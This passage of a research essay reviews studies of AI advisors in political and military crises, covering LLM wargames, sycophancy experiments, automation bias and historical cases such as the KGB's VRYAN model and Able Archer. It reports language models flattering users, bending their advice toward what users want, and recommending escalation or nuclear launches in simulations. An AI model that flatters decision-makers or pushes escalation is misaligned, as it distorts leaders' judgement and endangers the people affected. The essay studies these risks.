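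Even so, the contrast suggests a risk in using a model as a personal assistant. An assistant that staff set up to speak for the president, protect her legacy and remember her past promises has a role closer to the executive's than to the outside consultant's. Consulting several models may not help. When two copies of o4-mini discussed the investment as equals, they backed the failing division in 99 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent when one made the decision and the other advised. The experiment needs to be repeated, because the paper's average allocations for the two groups don't fit its overall average.

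### Two fixes an angry user might not want

Elbaum and Panter tested changes that a user can make without technical training. The de-escalation instruction reduced escalation by 57 percent. They also lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01. This reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33.

Both results come from one small model, Mistral 7B, which played the nations in a 14-day game that began without a conflict. Elbaum and Panter chose it partly because its developer had given it little safety training, which made it a hard test. They ran each version only ten times. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some of the reduction could reflect the kind of softness that invited an attack on the islands in the George Mason exercise.

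A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answers even more often. Roughly, a model that recommends a strike in 20 percent of its answers would almost stop doing so, but one that recommends it in 60 percent would do so nearly every time. In the nuclear benchmark, 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a lower temperature might remove many of them. Users would also find it harder to get the answer they want by repeating a question. But they could still reword it, and Lin and colleagues found large shifts under emotional steering even with randomness switched off.

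A furious president is unlikely to use either fix. She wants options that will hurt the neighbor, and because anger makes people feel certain, she may see no reason to ask for a milder view. Her staff could build both fixes into the assistant before any crisis. Her message would then conflict with the standing instruction, and none of these studies tested which one the model would follow.

The wording of that instruction would matter. In Elbaum and Panter's game, asking the model to balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted response cut escalation by 28 percent, about half as much as asking it to consider de-escalation did. In Touchent's game, telling Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. An instruction to think carefully could therefore increase escalation unless it also specifies what the model should consider.

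A standing instruction would also apply to calm users, so it might reduce strikes in every mood and leave the effect of anger as large as before, like advisor A in the invented comparison at the start. An assistant that added the instruction only when a message sounded angry would address anger more directly, but a leader who noticed this could avoid the instruction by writing more calmly.

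## Studies of people who use machine advice

A hawkish recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it. Several experiments gave people advice that came from a machine, or was presented as coming from one, and recorded what they did next. The oldest experiment most closely resembles a real crisis.

### A hostage crisis with the payoffs on screen

*GENIE* (Wilkenfeld, Kraus and colleagues, 1995) tested a decision aid of the same name in a simulated hijacking. A plane carrying mostly Indian passengers has landed in Pakistan, and its Sikh hijackers want India to release up to 800 prisoners. Three players, acting for India, Pakistan and the hijackers, negotiate by electronic message. They can end the crisis through a prisoner release, safe passage for the hijackers or a surrender. Either government can also storm the plane, and the hijackers can blow it up.

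Each outcome was worth a number of points to each player that changed over time. Everyone knew everyone else's points, so the difficulty was keeping track of them. An Indian player who wanted to compare four outcomes over 20 time periods for all three parties had to make 2,400 calculations. GENIE did this arithmetic and graphed the results. A player could see what a raid or a particular prisoner release would be worth later, see what the same choice would be worth to the hijackers, and find deals that suited several parties. GENIE also calculated what a player could count on after leaving the negotiations, and therefore which offers were worth taking. In effect, it showed players the bargaining range, but it did not choose their moves.

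The players were 57 political science students at the University of Maryland, in 19 groups of three. In ten groups the Pakistani player had GENIE, and in the other nine nobody did. Students without GENIE got the same information on paper and two hours of training in using it. They did about as well as the GENIE users on a quiz before the game. The researchers paid everyone according to the points they earned.

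| Result | Pakistan had GENIE (10 groups) | Nobody had GENIE (9 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in agreement | 7 | 4 |
| Games that ended in military action | 3 | 5 |
| Pakistan's average score | 599 | 471 |
| Hijackers' average score | 567 | 473 |
| India's average score | 443 | 454 |

This is weak evidence that GENIE prevented violence. If GENIE made no difference, a gap in agreements at least this favorable would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. None of the differences in scores was statistically significant either, and India, whose citizens were on the plane, did slightly worse.

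The students' motives differed much more clearly. After the game, they ranked their reasons for negotiating as they had. Those without GENIE ranked "upholding principle" near the top, at 1.9 on average. GENIE users ranked it 4.4 on average and tended to rank earning points higher. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that the pressure of the negotiation overwhelmed students without the aid, who then fell back irrationally on deeply held principles.

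The word "irrationally" seems too strong, because a government that refuses on principle to reward hijackers may be trying to prevent future hijackings, and the game covered only one. Still, the students were paid for points and knew how to calculate them, yet many pursued other goals until a machine kept their attention on the points.

### Humiliation with a price on it

The point system only partly removed humiliation from the problem. India and Pakistan lost points for damage to their image as the crisis dragged on, and the hijackers gained points for publicity. Standing therefore counted, but the designers had decided in advance how much it was worth and told everyone.

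GENIE's players could read off a graph how much a concession would hurt them. Real governments have no such figures, and their leaders have reasons to exaggerate the harm from a humiliating concession. Someone would have to enter the figures into a real aid, and on the night of the sinking that might be the president. If she gives revenge a high enough value, the graphs will correctly show that a strike on the port is her best option. She would then have a justification based on the same arithmetic that drew students away from their principles.

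The points also gave nobody a reason to want revenge. A rude message may have annoyed some students, but the researchers did not measure anger, so the experiment cannot show whether GENIE would work on someone furious.

People do not always act on the payoffs they are given. Two of the GENIE researchers later helped build a program that could play one side of a fishing dispute based on the 1995 quarrel between Canada and Spain. In *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008) tested it against students. The program was an opponent and gave no advice. Under the rules, some agreement was always better for both sides than force, and both sides knew the payoffs. In 45 games at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, human players still turned to force five times. They may have miscalculated, lost patience or lost their tempers.

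Kraus and colleagues also ran the game at Maryland, where students of government and politics earned less from their agreements than the Israeli computer science students had against the same program. The researchers suspect that the politics students cared less about points and more about how one should negotiate. A cabinet is probably more like the politics students than the computer science students.

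### Flattery after a quarrel

Unlike GENIE, which supplied figures, a language model also gives opinions, and these often match the user's own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to a model that disapproved of it.

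Those who heard endorsement were about 25 percent more convinced they were in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologize, change their behavior or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel that online readers had judged to be their fault, then read a single reply. The effects were larger, with endorsement raising conviction by 62 and 43 percent and lowering willingness to repair the relationship by 28 and 21 percent.

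The 25 percent figure compares people who talked to a flattering model with people who talked to a critical one. On the seven-point scale, the group that heard endorsement averaged roughly 5.2 and the group that heard disapproval roughly 4.2. Nobody in the experiment talked to a neutral model or to no model, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery raising scores and how much from criticism lowering them by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, which would not be simple to add, since they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

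On either reading, a model that can disapprove of people's actions leaves them more conciliatory than one that endorses whatever they did. The experiment does not show that a flattering advisor is worse than no advisor.

Two further results bear on how a government might design an assistant. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, some replies were warm and humanlike and others neutral and machinelike, but tone made no detectable difference to conviction or to willingness to make amends. This gives some support to Renic's doubts about calm machine analysis, since a neutral reply that endorses the user seems to have as much effect as a warm one. The other experiment told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much. A label warning the president that her advice came from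 an AI would therefore probably not reduce its influence on her.

People who thought their advisor was objective responded more strongly to flattery. An official planning system with maps and percentages may well look more objective than a chatbot.

The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. That fits Holmes and Wheeler's argument that leaders calm down when they see the adversary's fear, but nobody varied this feature separately, so it may not explain the replies' effect. People rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the model. A defense ministry that chose its assistant by asking officers which one they preferred could easily end up with a flattering one.

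### How far a quarrel resembles a crisis

Personal quarrels resemble crises between states in some ways. In both, each side has a grievance and apologizing hurts its pride. Neighboring states also have to keep dealing with each other, as relatives and colleagues often do.

In the imagined quarrels, online readers thought the participants had behaved badly, so by that standard their extra conviction was a mistake. The president, whose ship was sunk, may be entirely right that her country is the victim, but that does not settle whether she should bomb the port. The experiments also asked people about making amends, whereas her decision depends partly on whether she would accept an apology and compensation. Someone who feels more in the right might also demand more before forgiving, which would shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept, but that is a guess.

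The conflicts in the live chats were also in the past, so some of the anger had presumably faded. The other person in the conflict never responded, whereas an adversary in a military crisis can respond with missiles.

Most of the results also record only what participants said they intended to do. The exception is a set of letters they wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three quarters of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with half of those who had received endorsement. I would give this result more weight than the ratings, because a letter is something the other person could read.

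### Advice that people liked and did not follow

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included the group that Cheng and colleagues left out. They entered people in a lottery for £97, asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The 572 participants included the human advisors.

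People thought the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It wrote about eight times as much and gave more facts and reasons. It also affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. Yet the average gift was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

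That does not prove that AI advice had no effect. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, and a £10 fall would be a third of the average gift. The procedure may also have held people in place, since everyone who received advice first had to name an amount. (A president who has already told her ministers what she intends to do is in much the same position.)

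Still, the result makes it more plausible that people stay roughly where they started when an advisor mostly agrees with them, and that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found in the quarrel experiments came from the critical model. If so, a flattering assistant would do harm mainly by replacing someone who would have objected. In the charity experiment, human advisors openly challenged the user in only 3 percent of conversations, and the AI never did. But the experiment is a weak guide to how often human advisors object, because these advisors were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, and no one was angry at the charity.

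Maier and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence that AI flatters more than people do. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer in 51 percent of cases. Maier and colleagues object that arguing is the norm on such forums, so their readers are a harsh standard for comparison. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared the models with paid online workers. In the charity experiment, people and the AI gave advice under the same conditions, and the AI was again more agreeable, so the conclusion that AI flatters more than people do still holds.

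The researchers also put the donation question directly to ChatGPT-5.5, which gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Its advice had moved a long way toward the people it was talking to. This matters for the tests of advice in the previous section, because a model's answer to a single neutral question may be a poor guide to what the president would read after typing angrily for ten minutes. Nobody has shown that advice on the use of force changes as much as advice on charity, but a model that seems cautious when tested alone could give way to her.

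### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

People may also accept advice simply because a machine produced it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer.

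Participants changed their first answer 23 percent of the time after seeing a suggestion. The rate was probably higher when the advice contradicted them, since some suggestions agreed with their first answer. A human analyst influenced people most when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, but the AI influenced them most when the source was described as still in testing.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group changed their answers 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A senior politician who has used a chatbot for a year or two may be near the level of experience at which reliance was highest.

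Confident people were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed 18 percent of their answers, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong. Anger also makes people feel certain. If that certainty has the same effect as confidence earned through practice, an angry leader would be harder for any advisor to persuade, whether toward force or away from it. The experiment did not test the effect of anger.

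### Cadets and civilians

Military officers might behave differently from ordinary citizens, who do not identify aircraft as part of their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

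In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while civilians did so almost equally often for both.

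Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy and took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in practice, while the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than chance. Adjusting for skill did not remove the gap, but people who cannot tell the planes apart have good reason to accept any help offered.

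The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This probably doesn't show deep distrust of machines. The number of rounds used to calculate this figure matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers call the measure a proxy that cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

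For a tired duty officer looking at a radar screen, the results are moderately encouraging, because mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy can escalate a conflict by accident. They are less informative about the president. The participants' task had a correct answer and they had no reason to hope that the aircraft was hostile, whereas the president has a preference before she reads the first option. People in the quarrel experiments trusted a model more when it took their side. She might therefore defer to the assistant when it recommends the strike and find fault with it when it recommends waiting, and an average rate of deference would not show this difference.

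### Anger that software can recognize

An advisor might do better if it could tell when a dispute was turning into an exchange of insults. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, examined 2,025 online disputes between people playing a buyer and a seller. In the scenario, the buyer had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received a different one, but the seller was told that they had never advertised a Kobe Bryant jersey. Each had posted a nasty review of the other. They could negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies, or walk away and risk losing much of a bonus of up to $3.

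Participants failed to agree in 19 percent of the disputes. The rate was 33 percent in the quarter of conversations where participants later reported the most frustration, and 6 percent in the quarter where they reported the least.

The researchers had GPT-4o label the emotion in every message. Its anger scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported, which leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained. According to these labels, buyers usually began angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended without a deal, sellers responded to anger with anger, and both sides grew angrier. In disputes that settled, sellers mostly stayed calm and expressed more compassion at the start, and the buyers' anger faded.

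Rakshit and colleagues hope that software could notice such a spiral early and step in. But GPT-4o labeled conversations that had already ended, so the study does not show that stepping in would have helped. Calm may not have produced the settlements either, because a seller who is already prepared to give a refund can easily be pleasant.

The dispute over the jersey is more like a crisis than it may seem. Rakshit and colleagues cite earlier research in which anger won concessions in deal-making but provoked retaliation in disputes, where the two sides already have a relationship and cannot just find another partner. States also cannot choose other neighbors. An assistant could use this finding to warn the president that her draft reply is as angry as the neighbor's message.

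The program would be much less reliable at reading the neighbor's emotions. Participants in the study had little reason to hide or fake their feelings, but governments do both. A program that reads only words would give a staged outburst the same score as a real one. The researchers also point out that someone could use the same findings to make a conflict worse.

### Experts and an imaginary assistant

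Unlike the studies above, a 2024 exercise run by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, involved advice about war. Specialists in technology and in the region worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes what happened when the organizers offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

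The experts immediately asked how the system worked. They wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations before trusting them, and to weigh its advice against the views of the people in the room. The assistant became "just another voice in the process," and one that took up time. This is very different from changing an answer about an aircraft within seconds. However, one participant expected people to defer to such a system, and compared having it at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

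The delay might be useful if anger fades with time. But it came from unfamiliarity, and officials who had used the assistant every day for a year would probably stop asking. A government that wanted the delay would have to write it into its procedures.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also consider who builds the assistant, which the experiments don't cover. They expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems, which in Washington could give the Defense Department more influence over crisis decisions. The president's assistant belongs to her defense staff, so it may have a lot of information about ports and missiles but little about which foreign minister could carry a private message.

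The workshop was a discussion with no comparison group working without the assistant, and nobody measured whether the experts became more or less willing to use force. It is useful for the problems these experienced people noticed. For example, they found China's moves much harder to interpret once they believed an AI might be making them, and they could not tell whether an aggressive step was a decision or a malfunction.

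Chivvis and Kavanagh connect this to an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. People in the ultimatum game were more forgiving of a computer, but that computer had no government behind it for them to punish. The experiment tested AI in weapons rather than in advisors, and the neighbor may never learn that the president used an AI advisor. If it does, and her strike hits a hospital by accident, the neighbor may be less inclined to believe that it was an innocent mistake.

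### The size of a direct test

None of these studies provoked people in a simulated crisis, gave some of them an AI advisor and counted how many used force. Researchers could recruit enough people for such an experiment. As an invented example, suppose that without advice 20 percent of calm players and 50 percent of angry ones would strike, and that an advisor would lower the rate among angry players to 35 percent but not change the rate among calm ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference in the advisor's effect, researchers would need about 280 people in each of four groups (calm and angry, with and without the AI). The total, about 1,100 people, is less than half the number in the three quarrel experiments.

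A comparison with human advisors would require two more groups and another 560 people to give the advice. Officials are much harder to recruit in such numbers, and the 236 West Point cadets would not fill even one of the groups.

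## Decision aids in real crises

The students and cadets in these experiments had nothing to fear from the other side. In a few real confrontations, people commanding weapons have read a computer's warnings while badly frightened. The older systems could not hold a conversation, and we cannot know how each crisis would have gone without the computer. Still, the records show how fear can affect both what people ask a machine and how they interpret its answers.

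### A single number for Soviet weakness

The most detailed case is a Soviet program to detect an American surprise attack. Much of what outsiders know about the program's computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it with redactions in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

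By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders had begun to worry that the United States wanted the ability to destroy their nuclear forces in a single strike. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two powers without a computer model. The KGB built one to measure the danger and began running it in 1979.

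The model drew on a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor pool and currency reserves. The program combined these data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

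| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received results every month. A partly censored passage in the board's review mentions a claim that Moscow would attack first within a few weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the scores, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced the leaders' thinking.

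A score for relative power cannot show what the stronger side intends. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, even though it had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and its lead was far greater. The model expressed this existing fear as a number they could track.

Better data would not have reassured them, because the model may have been roughly right about the balance. Similar simulations by American analysts suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet planners thought they needed. Powell's work on commitment problems implies that an accurate measure of decline can itself be dangerous. Soviet military doctrine added to the danger because it held that whoever launched a massed nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming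 advantage.

The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and a numerical score seemed scientific to them. In the quarrel experiments, too, people responded more strongly to flattery from an advisor they thought objective. Unlike that flattery, the KGB model's output was bad news that matched its users' fears.

### Reports that Moscow wanted

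The KGB also looked for signs of an attack. Fischer (1997) recounts in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, that the KGB used its computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was, in effect, losing the Cold War. Ten years earlier, the Soviet foreign minister had boasted that nobody could settle any significant question without Moscow, so the estimate recorded a loss of status as well as security.

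In May, the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for evidence, known as RYAN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack." (The advisory board calls both the search and the computer model VRYAN, a longer form of the same name.)

Fischer leaves open whether the computer's estimate caused the alert that followed it. He points to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and to American naval and air operations near Soviet territory, some of which were psychological warfare. Andropov also held more alarmist views of American intentions than most of the Politburo. The estimate may have caused his fear or only confirmed it.

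*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files from the Stasi, the East German secret police, which helped with the search. By 1986 the Stasi had a catalog of 292 indicators, many of them concerning activity around government buildings in Washington, including in the White House parking lot. Jones finds the full catalog more rational than the partial lists published earlier. It covers, for example, two presidential planes equipped to operate during a nuclear war.

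Even sensible indicators can produce constant alarms when there are hundreds of them. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each of those 226 had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of appearing in any month for innocent reasons, about 11 would appear in a typical peacetime month. An analyst who already expected war could read those 11 as a pattern.

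Pressure from Moscow made the reports worse. From February 1983, according to the advisory board, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing. The political officers in London did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent whatever they could find. In March 1984, they forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise, which reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance."

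Another report concerned a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list because a country preparing for war might stock up on blood. Headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. KGB stations rarely gave specific sources for their reports, so readers in Moscow had no easy way to tell a newspaper story from a secret. The board describes a cycle in which leaders' concern produced more reports, which increased their concern.

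The officers in London reported what they knew Moscow wanted, against their own judgment, which resembles sycophancy in AI systems. An AI system that drafted such reports could speed up the cycle because it would always have more newspaper stories to draw on. It could also weaken the cycle by tracing each report to its origin and showing, for example, that half of them came from the same broadcast. The effect would depend largely on whether the system's owners rewarded it for finding threats or for being right.

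Some people inside the program saw the problem. In August 1984, the KGB's deputy director for foreign intelligence told Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, that they had to avoid being misled by their own indicators. Wolf wrote that they needed to constantly assess whether events were really a crisis. He also doubted the technology, noting that Soviet computer projects did not always get built. His doubt is a reason for caution about the model itself, because the advisory board knew of it only from secondhand reports.

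### How close war came in 1983

The fear grew in 1983. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, called him insane and a liar. In September, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, and the Kremlin reportedly concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to damage relations.

The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometers, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. An accurate advisor could have removed a real cause of fear if Soviet leaders had believed it over their own spies.

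From November 7 to 11, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. The advisory board found that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and, from November 4 to 10, suspended nearly all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. On November 8 or 9, Moscow asked its officers in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later wrote that there was no such alert.

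The board concluded that some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO attack, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger." It admitted that it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were. American intelligence agencies had detected no large-scale preparations for war, although the board doubted that they would have detected all of them.

Fischer agrees the Soviet fear was genuine but thinks talk of imminent war was exaggerated, since the superpowers were not in any crisis likely to become a full nuclear war. According to Schaefer and colleagues, some historians rank Able Archer second only to the Cuban missile crisis as the most dangerous event of the Cold War, while others consider it much less dramatic. The East German files do little to resolve the disagreement, because most date from 1984 or later and none is a RYAN report from November 1983.

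Much of this dispute is about what a mistake could have led to, not whether the fear was real. A frightened government can raise its readiness without being close to a launch. By Brecher and Wilkenfeld's definition, the exercise may even have been a crisis for some Soviet leaders without their American counterparts knowing it.

The computer's role in those five days is the least certain point. No public document shows that a score influenced the alert, and the exercise alone could explain it, because Soviet planners had long assumed that NATO would use a large maneuver as cover for a real attack. The reporting system probably added more to the fear than the score did, because the board could trace reports from the London station to Moscow, which responded by demanding more.

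### Calm analysts who were wrong

American analysts, without a comparable machine, made the opposite mistake. In official estimates for the president in May and August 1984, they asserted that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The advisory board found these judgments far too confident, given how little the United States knew about decisions in the Kremlin. Nothing suggests that the analysts were angry or afraid; they assumed that Soviet leaders must know the United States had no plan to attack.

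During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The board thought they had made the right decision, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what such signs might mean. Software that classified the Soviet alert as preparation for an attack might have started a spiral of alerts like the one in the Starfire scenario.

The board recommended giving leaders a few competing explanations instead of one conclusion. Each would have one weight for its likelihood and another for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. To use invented figures, suppose analysts had put the chance that the Soviet fear was genuine at only 20 percent, but thought that dismissing a genuine fear would be ten times as harmful as taking propaganda seriously. The expected harm would then be 0.2 × 10, or 2, for dismissing the fear and 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, for taking it seriously. With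 these figures, leaders should have acted as if the fear might be real even though it probably wasn't.

A language model could easily produce advice in this form. For the sunken patrol ship, it would present two explanations, that the neighbor attacked on purpose and that a frightened commander fired by mistake, and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting each. But a furious user could set the weights herself, as with GENIE's point values.

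The Soviet fear faded in late 1984 and 1985. The attack had not come, some of the leaders who most expected it had died or lost their posts, and the economy could not support a matching arms buildup. If the model worked as described, this economic weakness should have lowered the computer's score, so leaders seem to have grown calmer even though there was no obvious reason for their measured danger to fall. The RYAN reports nevertheless continued until at least April 1989. RYAN had helped sustain an anxiety that could have led to war, but Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the same anxiety may have contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's later turn toward disarmament.

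### False alarms that people doubted

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and within minutes they dismissed the warning. Exercise data had entered the live warning system. In a report to the Senate the following year, Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart credited people with catching the electronic system's error.

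On September 26, 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he distrusted the new system and that a real attack would hardly begin with so few missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. This account rests mainly on later recollections, including Petrov's own, and not on a published investigation like the American ones.

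Soviet leaders' fear of a surprise attack was near its height at the time, yet Petrov did not believe a direct warning of one. He and the Americans could test the warnings they received. The Americans could check other sensors, and Petrov could compare the five missiles reported with the hundreds he would have expected in a real attack. Readers of the RYAN reports had no such way to test a score of 45 out of 100. The KGB's stations might have provided one, but Moscow had asked them only for signs of war.

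The president with the sunken ship will more often be in the Politburo's position than in Petrov's. She can't use a radar screen to confirm an estimate that the neighbor plans a second attack, so her assistant would have to tell her what she should expect to see by morning if the estimate were wrong.

Human operators do not always catch a machine's mistakes. Chatham House notes that the American Patriot missile defense system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having people in the loop. The Patriot crews had far less time than an adviser reading a report, so their situation was more like a duty officer's than a head of state's.

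### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Crew members identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

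The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The airliner had been climbing the whole time, and its transponder had sent a civilian code. The investigators concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack might have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The crew had reason to be afraid, because fourteen months earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in the same waters and killed 37 sailors.

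The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby but not in the gunfight, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. That fits the idea that fear caused the error, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two ships also had different crews, equipment and captains.

The design of the displays also contributed. The Vincennes' large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read the numbers on a smaller display and notice whether they were rising. An assistant that reported that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than better radar. But a crew that was sure of an attack might not have listened, since the people in the aircraft identification experiment who felt most confident were the least likely to change their answers.

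The captain thought he was defending his ship and seems not to have wanted revenge. Fear had changed what the crew believed, so the right fact, stated plainly, might have changed the decision.

### AI in the crises of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which followed a terrorist attack on Indians in Kashmir. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that Narendra Modi's government was under growing domestic pressure to retaliate when it launched air strikes on nine sites on May 6. Pakistan had threatened to respond with the full range of its national power, a thinly veiled reference to nuclear weapons. The crisis combined public outrage, a leader with a reputation for strength and a nuclear rival, which are close to the conditions in which an advisor's influence would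 matter most.

The Indian Army used AI during Operation Sindoor. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, said in October 2025 that home-grown tools had sped up decisions and improved the army's picture of the battlefield. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* adds that the tools provided exact coordinates for strikes, with a human in the loop. According to The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, the army combined the tools with 26 years of data on Pakistani forces and puts their accuracy at 94 percent.

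These tools helped soldiers find targets after the government had decided to use force. The accuracy figure comes from the army itself, and even perfect accuracy in locating a battery would not show that hitting it was wise. None of these accounts describes Modi or his ministers asking an AI system whether to strike. The army's military language model was not yet working, and Sahni expected it within six months of his October briefing.

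Some scholars make a more hopeful claim, that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis and so reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. The army's accounts confirm that software tracked Pakistani forces, but they describe the purpose as targeting and do not mention nuclear units or fears that the data eased. The claim could still be true, since governments rarely publicize such moments, but it is not yet evidence that AI calmed anyone.

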